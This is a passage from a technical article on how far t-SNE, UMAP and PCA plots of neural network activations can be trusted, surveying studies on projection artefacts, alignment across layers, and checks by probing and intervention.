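Both methods involve random choices, so two runs on the same data can give different plots. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) measures how much UMAP plots vary on 31 data sets, including 5,013 word vectors from the language model Olmo 2. The researchers used the default settings and made 10 to 1,000 plots of each data set, with fewer for the largest sets. They compared each plot with the first after Procrustes alignment.

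The amount of variation differed greatly between data sets. For one data set of 200 points arranged in circles, even the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run, so two analysts with the same data and settings could disagree about how many groups there are.

A false pattern can persist across repeated runs. When the data were points from a single Gaussian cloud, the median plot of 1,000 runs looked almost identical to the plot from a single run. The plots all showed the same dense and sparse patches, which the underlying distribution does not have. This is probably because every run starts from the same neighbour graph, which contains the same chance irregularities.

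A better test changes the data slightly before each run. The researchers added random noise or left out some of the points, then aligned the resulting plots and took the median position of each point. Noise of 1% to 5% reduced the false patches without much effect on standard quality measures. Stronger noise damaged local neighbourhoods but often improved the overall arrangement.

### Finding out why a class is split

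If a class appears in two pieces, the cause may lie in the neighbour graph or in the way the program drew it. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, distinguish the two with measures that need only the graph and the class labels. Their precision is the share of a point's total link strength that goes to points of its own class. Their recall, in its most lenient form, is

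$$\frac{|T_i|}{|T_i| + |U_i|},$$

where $T_i$ contains the points of the same class that link directly to $i$, and $U_i$ contains those that $i$ cannot reach through any chain of links within the class. These measures differ from the precision and recall in the previous section, which compare neighbours on the plot with neighbours in the full space.

The researchers tried these measures on 19,029 nerve fibres from a brain scan, each described by 40 numbers and labelled with one of eight bundles. In one UMAP plot, a second bundle cut through the middle of the first. The split was a drawing error, because recall for the first bundle was very high, meaning its points were connected in the graph, and another run with the same settings drew it in one piece. Some points also had low precision because of links to the second bundle, so the two bundles really were close.

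High recall is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a single link between two halves of a class, however weak, brings this form of recall to 1. The second run strengthens the conclusion in this case. A stricter version of recall also counts missing direct links.

Another bundle broke into many pieces and had a recall near 0, which means that the graph itself was missing connections. The researchers estimated that a t-SNE perplexity of 606 would suit all eight bundles best, compared with a common default of 30. The broken bundle needed about 1,331 to become connected, but at such high settings other bundles began to crowd together, so no single perplexity showed every bundle well.

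Labels sometimes do not match the clusters in the data. In a set of motion recordings with six labelled activities, the UMAP graph closely linked three of the activities to each other and another two to each other, leaving only one clearly separate. An analyst who expects six clusters might keep adjusting the settings until six appear, although the data support about three.

### Measuring the gaps themselves

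The Gap Index of Ros and colleagues measures whether the empty areas of a plot correspond to empty areas in the full space. It joins the plotted points into a mesh of triangles that covers the whole plot without overlaps. Each triangle has three inputs as its corners, and the same three inputs also form a triangle in the full space. The area of that triangle follows from its side lengths $a$, $b$ and $c$ by Heron's formula,

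$$\sqrt{s(s-a)(s-b)(s-c)}, \qquad s = \frac{a+b+c}{2}.$$

Let $A_t$ be triangle $t$'s share of the total area on the plot and $\hat{A}_t$ its share of the total area in the full space. The Gap Index then simplifies to

$$\frac{\sum_t |A_t - \hat{A}_t|}{\sum_t \max(A_t, \hat{A}_t)}.$$

A score of 0 means that every triangle has the right share, and the worst possible score is 1. Using shares makes the score independent of the plot's size. The analyst can also colour triangles red where the plot has stretched them and blue where it has compressed them.

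To test the Gap Index, Ros and colleagues placed 5,000 random points inside a 200-dimensional ball, plotted them with MDS, and then shifted the points around 50 anchors until false gaps opened. The index rose from 0.444 to 0.745, while stress and trustworthiness hardly changed.

They also applied it to a small network that recognises handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. The t-SNE plot of its last hidden layer, which has 64 dimensions, shows ten compact clusters, one for each digit. The plot's Gap Index is 0.81, compared with 0.63 for an MDS plot. The index equals $2m/(1+m)$, where $m$ is the fraction of the plot's area that would have to move to other triangles to give every triangle its correct share. That fraction is about 68% for t-SNE and 46% for MDS.

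The colours show that t-SNE compressed most of the clusters and stretched the space between them. Because it stretched some gaps more than others, Ros and colleagues infer that 5 and 8, 0 and 6, 0 and 8, and 4 and 9 are closer in the network than they appear on the plot. They find this reasonable because the digits in each pair have similar shapes. The colours also suggest that the 1s are more tightly packed than the plot shows, and the 5s more spread out. An analyst could check these claims directly by comparing average distances within and between the digits in all 64 dimensions.

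The Gap Index can also miss distortions. When MDS draws four equidistant images as a square, the index is 0 even though the plot distorts the distances, because the two triangles that make up the square have equal areas, as do the corresponding triangles in the full space. When all distances in the full space are nearly equal, all the triangles there have similar areas, so the index mostly reflects how evenly the points are spread over the plot.

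### The dispute over single-cell plots

Biologists have argued most openly about whether such plots are worth drawing. Single-cell data record the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, and researchers routinely plot them with t-SNE or UMAP to look for cell types. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) concluded that the distortions make these plots counterproductive for exploring data.

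The average Jaccard distance between each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the plot and its 30 nearest in the full space was consistently above 0.7. This distance is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. At 0.7, two sets of 30 share about 14 cells. The plots also poorly preserved the order of cell types by distance, with correlations of at most 0.4. Among groups of cells that were all about equally far apart in the full space, the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance was 4 to 200 times greater on the plot.

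Distortion in UMAP plots made two methods for merging data from different laboratories look very different. Both mixed the cells about equally well in the full space, but on the plots one appeared to mix them well and the other hardly at all.

Chari and Pachter's best-known argument uses Picasso, a neural network that forces cells into any chosen outline, such as an elephant. They measured how well the elephant plot preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type. It did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, or better, and they took this as evidence that the shapes in ordinary plots are arbitrary too.

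In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reproduced the elephant's scores but objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. They added measures of neighbourhoods and classes on the same three data sets.

| Measure, using ten neighbours | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours on the plot predict a cell's type | over 90% | under 62% |
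| Neighbours on the plot are also neighbours in the full space | over 15% | under 5% |

Every method kept fewer than 40% of the true neighbours. The two rows are compatible because a cell's neighbours on the plot can be the wrong individuals but still be close to it in the original data and belong to the right type. A reader can therefore often trust the plot to show what type of cell surrounds a point, but not which individual cells.

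The labels in this comparison came from clustering the same data, which could favour methods that also produce clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated data with known cell types. t-SNE and UMAP again separated the types, while PCA and the elephant-shaped plot did not. This makes it hard to argue that t-SNE and UMAP plots are as arbitrary as the elephant-shaped one.

The two groups' results conflict on how well neighbours on a plot predict a cell's label. Chari and Pachter found that they did consistently worse than neighbours in more dimensions, while Lause and colleagues found that they did as well as neighbours in the full space, or better. Lause and colleagues used partly different data and ten neighbours instead of 50, so the results may depend on the data set and the size of the neighbourhood.

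Lause and colleagues also report much higher silhouette scores on the plots than in the full space. They suggest that noise obscures the clusters in the full space, so preserving the distances there may be undesirable. Their simulation supports this for data with real cell types. But the score of Bergam and colleagues' impostor would rise even more, so an analyst cannot tell from the increase alone whether a plot has recovered structure or exaggerated it.

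Both sides agree that the plots distort distances and should not be used for quantitative analysis. Lause and colleagues still recommend them for forming hypotheses, as long as researchers check each hypothesis in the full space. Chari and Pachter had already objected that analysts tend to adjust the settings until they see what they expect. They also point out that common software uses the same neighbour graph for clustering and projection, so a plot that agrees with the clusters does not independently confirm them.

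For network activations, the labels usually come from the data set rather than clustering, which removes this circularity. An analyst can find the ten nearest neighbours of each image in all 512 dimensions of ResNet-18's pooled layer and count how many share its class. The count shows whether the classes are separate in the layer, and comparing the average distances within and between classes shows how far apart they are.

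## Comparing layers and following paths through them

To see how a network arrives at the arrangement in its last layer, analysts often draw one plot per layer, or one per stage of training, and compare them side by side. The program fits each plot separately, so much of a cluster's movement from plot to plot can come from the projection, though readers interpret it as a change in the network.

### Movement that is not in the data

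Procrustes alignment removes the arbitrary rotation, reflection and shift between separate MDS plots, but t-SNE and UMAP can also put whole clusters in different places. Cantareira and Paulovich (2020), in *A Generic Model for Projection Alignment Applied to Neural Network Visualization*, plotted 2,000 handwritten digits at the last two hidden layers of a small image network. They knew the two sets of activations were similar and started both UMAP runs from the same settings, but some clusters still changed places. Alignment could not correct this, because rotating a whole plot cannot swap two clusters and leave the others in place.

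An analyst can try starting each plot from the previous step's plot. Rauber, Falcão and Telea (2016), in *Visualizing Time-Dependent Data Using Dynamic t-SNE*, tested this on 100 identical copies of the 512-dimensional activation vectors of 2,000 digits, taken after one epoch (one pass through the training data). t-SNE ran for 1,000 iterations on each copy. The plots changed considerably between the first copy and the fiftieth, and kept changing slowly until the hundredth, because t-SNE had not finished arranging the points. If the copies had come from 100 epochs of training, a reader could easily have mistaken the change for learning.

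### Aligned and joint plots

Dynamic t-SNE, which Rauber and colleagues proposed instead, fits all the plots at once and charges every point for moving. If $C_t$ is the ordinary t-SNE mismatch at step $t$ and $y_i^{(t)}$ is the position of input $i$ at that step, it minimises

$$\sum_t C_t + \frac{\lambda}{2n} \sum_i \sum_t \left\| y_i^{(t)} - y_i^{(t+1)} \right\|^2.$$

The researchers tested it on ten clusters in 100 dimensions that only became more compact at each step. The clusters jumped around from plot to plot with $\lambda = 0$, but stayed in place and shrank with $\lambda = 0.1$.

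The penalty also makes early plots resemble later ones. If two classes are clearly separated in a late plot, the penalty pushes the early plots towards separating them too. An analyst therefore can't use dynamic t-SNE to find the epoch at which the classes separated.

Cantareira and Paulovich's version pulls each point towards its average position over all the plots. Because it matches only positions on the plane, it can compare layers of very different sizes, such as one with 3,920 dimensions and one with 40. It distorted the distances between class centres less than dynamic t-SNE did, with an average error of 0.37 against 0.50. But the paper doesn't give this error for unaligned UMAP, so it is unclear how much the alignment reduced accuracy.

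A joint projection puts the activation vectors from every step into one plot, so there are no separate fits to reconcile. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017) plotted 2,000 digits at six epochs as 12,000 points and joined each digit's six positions into a trail. For successive layers, they instead started every layer's plot from the t-SNE plot of the first hidden layer. The clusters hardly moved over four layers, and the researchers inferred that the later layers mainly tighten groups that the first has already formed. The shared start weakens this inference. According to the dynamic t-SNE paper, points that begin far apart on a t-SNE plot exert little force on each other, so the program may be unable to leave its starting layout.

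Joint plots have to fit more points on the same plane. Plotting 1,000 images at ten epochs instead of one raises the smallest possible ratio of longest to shortest distance from about 31 to 99, by the disc-packing bound from the third section.

Vernier, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Time-Dependent Multidimensional Projection Techniques*, measured the trade-off between stability and accuracy in plots of ten data sets that change over time. They recorded the share of each point's neighbours that a plot kept, and how well the distance a point moved on the plot correlated with the distance it moved in the full space.

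| Projection | Neighbours kept | Correlation of movements |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, each step separately | 0.573 | 0.020 |
| t-SNE, all steps jointly | 0.432 | 0.329 |
| Dynamic t-SNE | 0.408 | 0.184 |
| UMAP, each step separately | 0.542 | 0.119 |
| UMAP, all steps jointly | 0.387 | 0.264 |
| PCA, each step separately | 0.493 | 0.312 |
| PCA, all steps jointly | 0.485 | 0.586 |

In separate t-SNE plots, how far a point moves is almost unrelated to how far its vector moved. Joint t-SNE strengthens this relationship but loses about a quarter of the neighbours that separate plots keep. Dynamic t-SNE does worse than joint t-SNE on both measures, although it was designed for stability. Joint PCA loses almost no accuracy, with stress rising only from 0.431 to 0.442.

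These are averages, and only one of the ten data sets consists of a network's activations, which have just ten dimensions. The measure also uses positions as drawn, so a flipped axis counts as movement. Applying Procrustes alignment to the separate PCA plots may therefore provide some of joint PCA's advantage over them.

Later tools build alignment into the embedding. *NeuroMapper* (2022) uses an aligned form of UMAP to follow one block of ResNet-50 through training. *DeepVisualInsight* (2022) makes the penalty depend on how many neighbours an input shares between successive epochs, so it holds the input in place on the plot only to the extent that its neighbours stayed the same. *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024) jointly embeds the hidden states of recurrent networks from throughout training, and reports that large changes in the embedding coincide with changes in accuracy and loss. This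 is good evidence that the network changed at those moments, but weaker evidence that the plot shows the shape of the change correctly.

### Comparing distances without a plot

To check whether two layers arrange the same inputs similarly, an analyst can compare the distances between inputs in each layer's full activation space instead of using two-dimensional plots. Each layer gives one distance per pair of inputs, so the two sets of distances can be compared even if the layers have different numbers of dimensions. Their rank correlation is 1 if both layers rank all the pairs in the same order by distance. Rotating, shifting or uniformly enlarging one layer's activation vectors doesn't change it.

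This comparison has no projection error, but its result depends on the metric. A low correlation between layers 9 and 11 of GPT-2, for example, could come from just the three dominant dimensions of layer 9. Because the correlation is a single number, it can also stay high when a few inputs have moved a long way. For each image, the analyst can count how many of its ten nearest neighbours in one layer are also among its ten nearest in the other. With 1,000 images, two unrelated layers would share about 0.1 neighbours per image on average.

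*Geometric and Topological Inference for Deep Representations of Complex Networks* (2022) combines the two approaches. It computes the distances at each time step separately, embeds each set in a few dimensions, and then jointly aligns the embeddings with a version of Procrustes alignment for more than two plots. Each step can therefore have its own axes, which helps because a single two-dimensional view can merge states that are distinct in the network. But if two steps allow several equally good layouts, as the four equidistant images do, the choice between those layouts is still arbitrary after alignment.

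*TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019) uses a graph, rather than plotted distance, to show how activations are related. The program sorts the activation vectors of one layer by length and divides the range of lengths into overlapping intervals. Within each interval, it groups vectors that lie close together in the full space. Each group becomes a node, and a line joins two nodes if they share an input. The reader looks for branches and loops and can ignore the distances between nodes on the screen. The researchers used the graphs on InceptionV1 (an image network), ResNet-18 and BERT, and found that branches often corresponded to meaningful distinctions between classes.

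The graph needs no alignment between layers, but it depends on the sorting rule, the intervals and the threshold for "close together". If one dimension dominates the length of the vectors, the program effectively sorts inputs by that dimension. The threshold is hard to set when distances are nearly equal. Among 1,000 random Gaussian points in 512 dimensions, a threshold of 28 leaves almost every point on its own, while 31 joins almost all of them. A branch that appears at one layer but not the next may therefore come from these settings.

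### Why weights for one ResNet-18 stage do not fit another

An analyst who has found useful dimension weights at one layer of ResNet-18 mostly can't apply them at another. The sixteen convolutional layers after the first form four stages, whose layers produce 64, 128, 256 and 512 grids, or channels. Averaging each grid gives an activation vector with one number per channel. A list of 512 weights can't be applied to a vector of 64 numbers, and channel 10 of one stage has no particular relation to channel 10 of the next, because the parameters between them mix all the channels.

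Translating the weights doesn't work either. Suppose the step from one stage to the next were just multiplication by a matrix $M$. If two inputs differ by $\Delta$ before the step, their squared weighted distance after it is

$$\sum_k w_k \Big(\sum_m M_{km}\,\Delta_m\Big)^2.$$

Expanding the square produces products such as $\Delta_1 \Delta_2$, which weights on single dimensions cannot reproduce, as the example of the sum of two dimensions showed. Within a stage, channel numbering carries over to some extent because ResNet's shortcut connections add each block's input to its output channel by channel. For example, channel 10 after one block contributes directly to channel 10 after the next.

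The analyst can carry over the moved images instead of the weights. The target distances between these images are the same at every stage, so inverse WMDS can fit new weights at each one. But a comparison of the fits would favour later stages because they have more weights to adjust. If someone splits six images into two arbitrary groups of three, about 6 of 64 unrelated dimensions separate the groups by chance, compared with about 51 of 512. A fair comparison would score images the analyst didn't move and use shuffled groups at each stage.

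The WMDS studies on ResNet-18 used only the 512 pooled values at the end, so it is unknown whether reweighting works at earlier stages. Colour histograms were enough to pick out green ground in *DeepVA*, so an early stage might be enough for that too, while antlers might need a late one. Averaging over positions could also lose more information at early stages, because the first stage's grids have 3,136 positions and the last stage's have 49.

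A transformer's residual stream, its running activation vector, keeps the same dimensions from block to block. Dimension 10 after block 5 is the same slot as dimension 10 after block 6, so an analyst can apply one set of weights at every layer or run a joint PCA over all layers. The same weights may still have different effects at different layers, because a dimension's variance can change greatly between them, so the analyst should standardise each layer first. The network can also use the same slot for different information at different depths. Virginia Tech's systems for text provide no test of shared weights, because they fine-tuned BERT instead of weighting its dimensions.

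### Smooth arcs from random steps

If the inputs or steps have an order, analysts often join the points of a PCA plot into a path, which is frequently a smooth arc. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that a path of purely random steps gives the same arc (*PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, 2018), so the arc alone is not evidence of organised change.

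In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, almost any two steps are at right angles. For steps of length 1, the squared distance between positions $s$ and $t$ is then close to $|t - s|$. Every such walk has nearly the same table of distances, so every one gives nearly the same PCA plot. For a long walk of $n$ steps, the position at step $t$ on component $k$ is approximately

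$$\frac{\sqrt{2n}}{\pi k} \cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right).$$

The variance along component $k$ is proportional to the square of the factor in front, and so to $1/k^2$. Since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, component $k$ holds a share of $6/(\pi^2 k^2)$ of the total. The first component holds 61% and the second 15%. Together they hold 76%, which the paper rounds up to about 80%.

The identity $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$ makes the second coordinate a quadratic function of the first, so the path is an arc of a parabola. Plots of other pairs of components show more elaborate loops and waves, known as Lissajous curves.

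The path looks smooth because PCA discards most of the length of each step. In a walk of 1,000 steps, each step has a length of 1 in the full space but less than 0.06 on the plot, so a path that turns at a right angle at every step appears as a gentle curve. The distance from start to end, which is the longest, shrinks only from 31.6 to 28.5.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed the formula with a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, then compared it with the parameters of ResNet-50-v2 during training. The parameters' trajectories looked much like those of a random walk, except that the first component held more of the variance, which fits a steady drift in one direction. The network learned to classify 71% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, so its parameters were not moving aimlessly. An analyst therefore can't tell from an arc alone whether the movement was aimless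 or came from learning.

Their experiments concern parameters, but the same mathematics applies to activation vectors. Suppose each of a transformer's 32 blocks adds a vector to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, and these vectors have equal lengths and unrelated directions. A token's path through the layers is then a random walk, and the first two principal components again account for about 61% and 15% of its variance.

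A high percentage of explained variance does not by itself show that a plot is reliable, though analysts often report it as evidence. A path of random steps would have 76% of its variance on the plot's two axes, and with unordered inputs a high percentage can come from a single large dimension, like the one with 72% of the variance in the second section. The percentage measures how much of the spread the plot retains, and that spread may have little to do with the analyst's question.

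Data other than random walks can also produce such patterns. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes "phantom oscillations", waves that PCA can produce from noise, from smooth variation over time or space, or from small shifts between observations. Each component then has its own frequency, and the slowest waves explain the most variance. The paper argues that its own plots are different because, in a network trained on nuclear physics, the first two components of the vectors for proton numbers separate even numbers from odd ones. Alternating at every number is the fastest possible oscillation, so smoothness alone would put it among the last components.

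*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) is more cautious, treating a trend in its PCA plots as meaningful only because the models' loss on unfamiliar kinds of data follows the same trend.

### A curve that a language model uses

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic changed a language model's activations along a curve to see what the model would do. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which first appeared in October 2025, studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line already contains.

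The researchers averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. The first six components held 95% of the variance, and in the first three the averages formed a twisting curve like a helix. Neither fact is strong evidence alone. The first six components of a long random walk would hold about 91% of its variance, by the formula above. Gurnee and colleagues also show that ripples appear whenever many points, each similar only to its neighbours in a sequence, are fitted into a few dimensions.

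The stronger evidence comes from two interventions. The first set the leading components to zero at one early layer, with random subspaces of the same size as a baseline. The model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. The second intervention used a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and whose next word, "aluminum", would not fit. At three early layers and the last two tokens, it subtracted the average vector for 42 and added the average for another count. Changing only the six components was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

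These tests show that the model uses position along the curve, but they don't explain the curvature. To explain it, the researchers examined the parameters of the attention heads that detect the end of a line. In the residual stream, the directions for character counts and line widths are weakly aligned, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. One head rotates them so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger line width, which makes the head respond when the line is nearly full. A linear map couldn't rotate the counts this way if they were stored along a single straight line.

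Distances along this curve depend on all six components. A helix viewed from one end looks like a circle, so a two-dimensional plot from that angle would wrongly show counts a full turn apart as neighbours.

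## What an analyst can conclude from a plot

In controlled studies, readers found clusters in projections fairly well but were poor at judging which clusters lie close together. An analyst relies on that second judgement when using a plot to conclude which classes a network represents as similar.

### How well people read projections

In *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed 60 people grey scatterplots of eight labelled data sets, each drawn with twelve projections. The data sets had between 151 and 1,083 points in three to eight classes. Participants drew a loop around the points that answered each question. The researchers measured precision as the share of circled points that belonged to the correct class.

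| Task | Average precision | Best projection | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the separate clusters | 0.69 | 0.89 (UMAP) | – |
| Find the cluster that contains a marked point | 0.67 | 0.86 (UMAP) | 0.21 |
| Find the cluster nearest to a marked one | 0.32 | 0.44 (UMAP) | 0.28 |
| Find the densest cluster | 0.29 | 0.41 (t-SNLE, a linear variant of t-SNE) | 0.21 |

The last column is a rough baseline, the expected score of someone who could see the true classes but circled one at random. With $K$ classes, the chance of circling the nearest cluster is $1/(K-1)$, which averages 0.28 over the eight data sets. Real readers averaged 0.32, so they did little better than guessing.

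These scores combine errors by the projection with errors by the reader. If a plot shows the wrong cluster as nearest, even a careful reader will choose it. The conditions were also favourable. Xia and colleagues picked data sets whose classes at least one projection could separate. For the methods with an adjustable neighbourhood size, 20 other students, who knew the number and size of the classes, chose the best of five settings. An analyst exploring unfamiliar activations has no such help. In an earlier study by Sedlmair and colleagues, visual inspection failed to match the data's classes in more than half of the cases, according to *An Examination of Grouping and Spatial Organization Tasks for High-Dimensional Data Exploration* (2020).

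People also tend to prefer plots with clear clusters, whether or not those plots suit the question. Xia and colleagues asked participants to rank the plots by how well they separated clusters. UMAP came first, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a linear method, came last. But in the nearest-cluster task the two methods had almost the same precision, and participants circled 75% of the correct cluster's points on NMF plots, compared with 54% on UMAP plots.

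In *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections*, Doh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that people favour visually interesting projections over faithful ones, especially when colours mark the classes and viewing time is short. Activation plots nearly always use such colours. *Priming and Anchoring Effects in Visualization* found in five studies that people's judgement of how separated the classes are in a scatterplot sometimes depends on which plots they saw before. Someone who looks through a network's layers in order could therefore misjudge one layer because of the plot before it.

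### What researchers use t-SNE and UMAP for

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 papers on software for exploring data through interactive graphics. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. Jeon and colleagues considered both methods suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for comparing distances, densities or the separation of classes. Many papers used them for these comparisons anyway, and more than 40% of the 136 papers gave no reason for their choice of projection. The pattern was similar among papers published after widely read guides to t-SNE (2016) and UMAP (2019) had warned about these problems.

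Jeon and colleagues' classification of tasks is open to dispute. They cite Xia and colleagues as evidence that methods like PCA help people compare distances between clusters more accurately, but Xia and colleagues rejected that hypothesis. UMAP had higher precision than PCA in the nearest-cluster task (0.44 against 0.39), though readers of PCA plots found more of the correct cluster's points. Jeon and colleagues also cite the study as evidence about finding outliers, which was not one of its four tasks. Bergam and colleagues found that t-SNE can hide extreme outliers, which suggests that it is less suitable for finding them than the review assumes. These disputes affect the review's count of misuses but not its finding about the lack of stated reasons.

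### Testing whether inputs are close and classes separate

Suppose a plot of ResNet-18's pooled layer shows teapots in one clump and coffee mugs in another, with one mug among the teapots. An analyst might infer that this mug is close to the teapots in the full space, that the layer separates the two classes, that a particular dimension encodes the difference, or that the network uses it. These claims need different tests because any of them can be true while another is false.

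The stray mug may be a false neighbour. The analyst can compute its distance in all 512 dimensions to a teapot near it in the plot, then count how many other images are closer to that teapot. The two are close if the mug ranks third among 999 images, but not if it ranks 400th. The rank is easier to interpret than the distance, because distances in many dimensions tend to be nearly equal.

To test whether the layer separates the classes, the analyst can train a linear probe on the full activation vectors and test it on held-out images. In so many dimensions, accuracy on the training images is almost no evidence of separation. In 1965, Thomas Cover calculated how many ways a flat boundary can divide a set of points into two groups. If the points have no special alignment, a flat boundary in 512 dimensions can produce every possible division of up to 513 points, and about 79% of the possible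 divisions of 1,000 points. A probe that classifies 500 training images perfectly would therefore probably have done so with random labels too.

Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels shows what accuracy to expect by chance on new images. For example, the shuffled runs reveal that if 90% of the photographs show teapots, a classifier can score 90% by always predicting "teapot". They also show how much the score varies when the test set is small. With 200 test images, half from each class, random guessing gives 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. A score of 55% would be weak evidence that the classifier does better than chance, and 70% would be strong evidence.

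A layer can also separate two classes that a plot shows as mixed. Suppose each of the 512 dimensions has a variance of 1 within each class, and the class averages differ by 4 in one dimension and are equal in the rest. A classifier that uses this dimension is right about 98% of the time. But the average squared distance is 1,024 within a class and 1,040 between classes, so the typical distance rises only from 32.0 to about 32.2. MDS could easily hide this difference. PCA would probably show the separation, because the dimension's variance across both classes is 5 and the others' is 1, but not if ten other dimensions had variances of 50.

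### Testing whether a dimension encodes a concept

When an analyst raises the weight of one dimension and the images line up from mugs to teapots, the dimension may encode "teapot", or it may respond to something else that the images have in common, as with the deer and antler dimensions in *DeepVA*. Other dimensions may vary with the class just as well.

An analyst who suspects that one of a layer's 512 dimensions represents teapots should compare it with other directions in the layer, for example by training one classifier on that dimension alone and another on the remaining 511. If both identify teapots well, the other dimensions also carry information about teapots. If the first does well and the second does no better than chance, the evidence that this dimension represents teapots is much stronger. If neither does well but a classifier trained on all 512 does, the concept depends on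 a combination of dimensions.

Choosing the best of 512 dimensions also creates false discoveries. With 50 teapots and 50 mugs, an unrelated dimension's correlation with the class has a standard deviation of about 0.1. Among 512 independent unrelated dimensions, the largest correlation would be about 0.3 in magnitude. On new photographs, that dimension's correlation would average zero, so the analyst should choose the dimension on one set of photographs and test it on another.

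The new images should also come from a different source. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that a neuron can seem to encode one simple concept when researchers look at only one collection of text, even though it encodes something more complicated. They attributed this partly to the narrow range of sentences in common collections. For the teapot dimension, an analyst could try drawings, teapots outdoors, and other objects with spouts.

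### Testing whether the network uses it

Even a dimension that reliably distinguishes teapots from mugs may have no effect on the network's choice between them. The analyst has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. At the pooled layer of ResNet-18, the effect follows from a formula, because only a linear step and the softmax come afterwards. If $W_{tk}$ and $W_{mk}$ are the parameters that connect dimension $k$ to the teapot and mug scores, adding $\Delta$ to that dimension multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by

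$$e^{(W_{tk} - W_{mk})\,\Delta}.$$

If the parameters differ by 0.5 and $\Delta$ is 2, the ratio of teapot's probability to mug's increases by a factor of about 2.7. If the parameters are equal, the ratio stays the same, even if the dimension separates the classes perfectly on a plot.

In earlier layers, the analyst has to run the rest of the network on the changed activations. It helps to compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt the output. The new values should also be realistic, for example copied from another image, since values the network never produces may cause failures unrelated to the concept.

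### Simplifications that failed on new data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that such a test can succeed on familiar inputs and fail on new ones. They trained small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the matching opening bracket, which may be many positions back.

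The model finds the matching bracket with attention, which compares a query vector at the current position with key vectors at earlier positions. The researchers plotted these vectors in two dimensions and coloured them by nesting depth. The plots suggested a simple procedure in which one layer computes the depth and the next finds the most recent unmatched bracket at that depth.

They then tested how much of the model's behaviour such simplified views capture. From 1,000 training strings, they found the directions that account for most of the keys and queries, using the same mathematics as PCA, then removed everything else and ran the model. With only four of 32 dimensions, the model made nearly the same predictions as before on arrangements of brackets it had seen in training. On new arrangements, the full model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often gave different answers.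 With eight dimensions, the simplified model also failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the full model handled correctly.

The leading directions seem to have captured coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even. These were enough for familiar strings, but new ones required finer distinctions. When the researchers instead simplified the model by making it attend only to the highest-scoring position, it did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. An analyst who studies a simplified version of a network can therefore underestimate or overestimate the original.

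The problem also appeared in four-layer models that Friedman and colleagues trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time. For repeated words, simplifying one head to 16 dimensions left 75% of the correct predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in unfamiliar programming languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no noticeable gap. They suggest this is because human-written code contains enough other clues to the right bracket.

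They offer two explanations for the failures. The leading directions came from training data, so including new kinds of input might improve them. A network can also represent an important feature weakly, and a method that keeps only the directions of greatest variance then discards it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrated the second problem in a small network trained to recognise an easy feature and a hard one. With only two principal components kept, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard one better than chance. A two-dimensional PCA plot of that network's activations would therefore have left out information it needed to identify the hard feature.

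Friedman and colleagues studied only small models and simplified one component at a time, so the size of the effect in large language models is uncertain. An analyst should therefore repeat any intervention on inputs unlike those used to draw the plot.

### Weekdays on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found evidence that a network uses the circular structure they had seen in plots of its activations. They searched the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for groups of related directions. In some of the resulting plots, the days of the week lay on a circle in the correct order, as did the months of the year.

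The circle alone does not show that a model calculates with it. Suppose the similarity between two days' activation vectors depends only on how far apart they are in the week, and falls as that separation grows. PCA then always puts day $k$ at a position proportional to

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right),$$

apart from a rotation or reflection. The days form a perfect circle in the right order. This pattern of similarity could arise just because neighbouring days appear in similar sentences, even if the model never counts forward from one day to another.

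Engels and colleagues asked language models questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. GPT-2 got 8 and 10 right, about as many as guessing would produce. GPT-2's activations also formed a circle of weekdays, so an analyst with only the plots could not have told which model could do this arithmetic.

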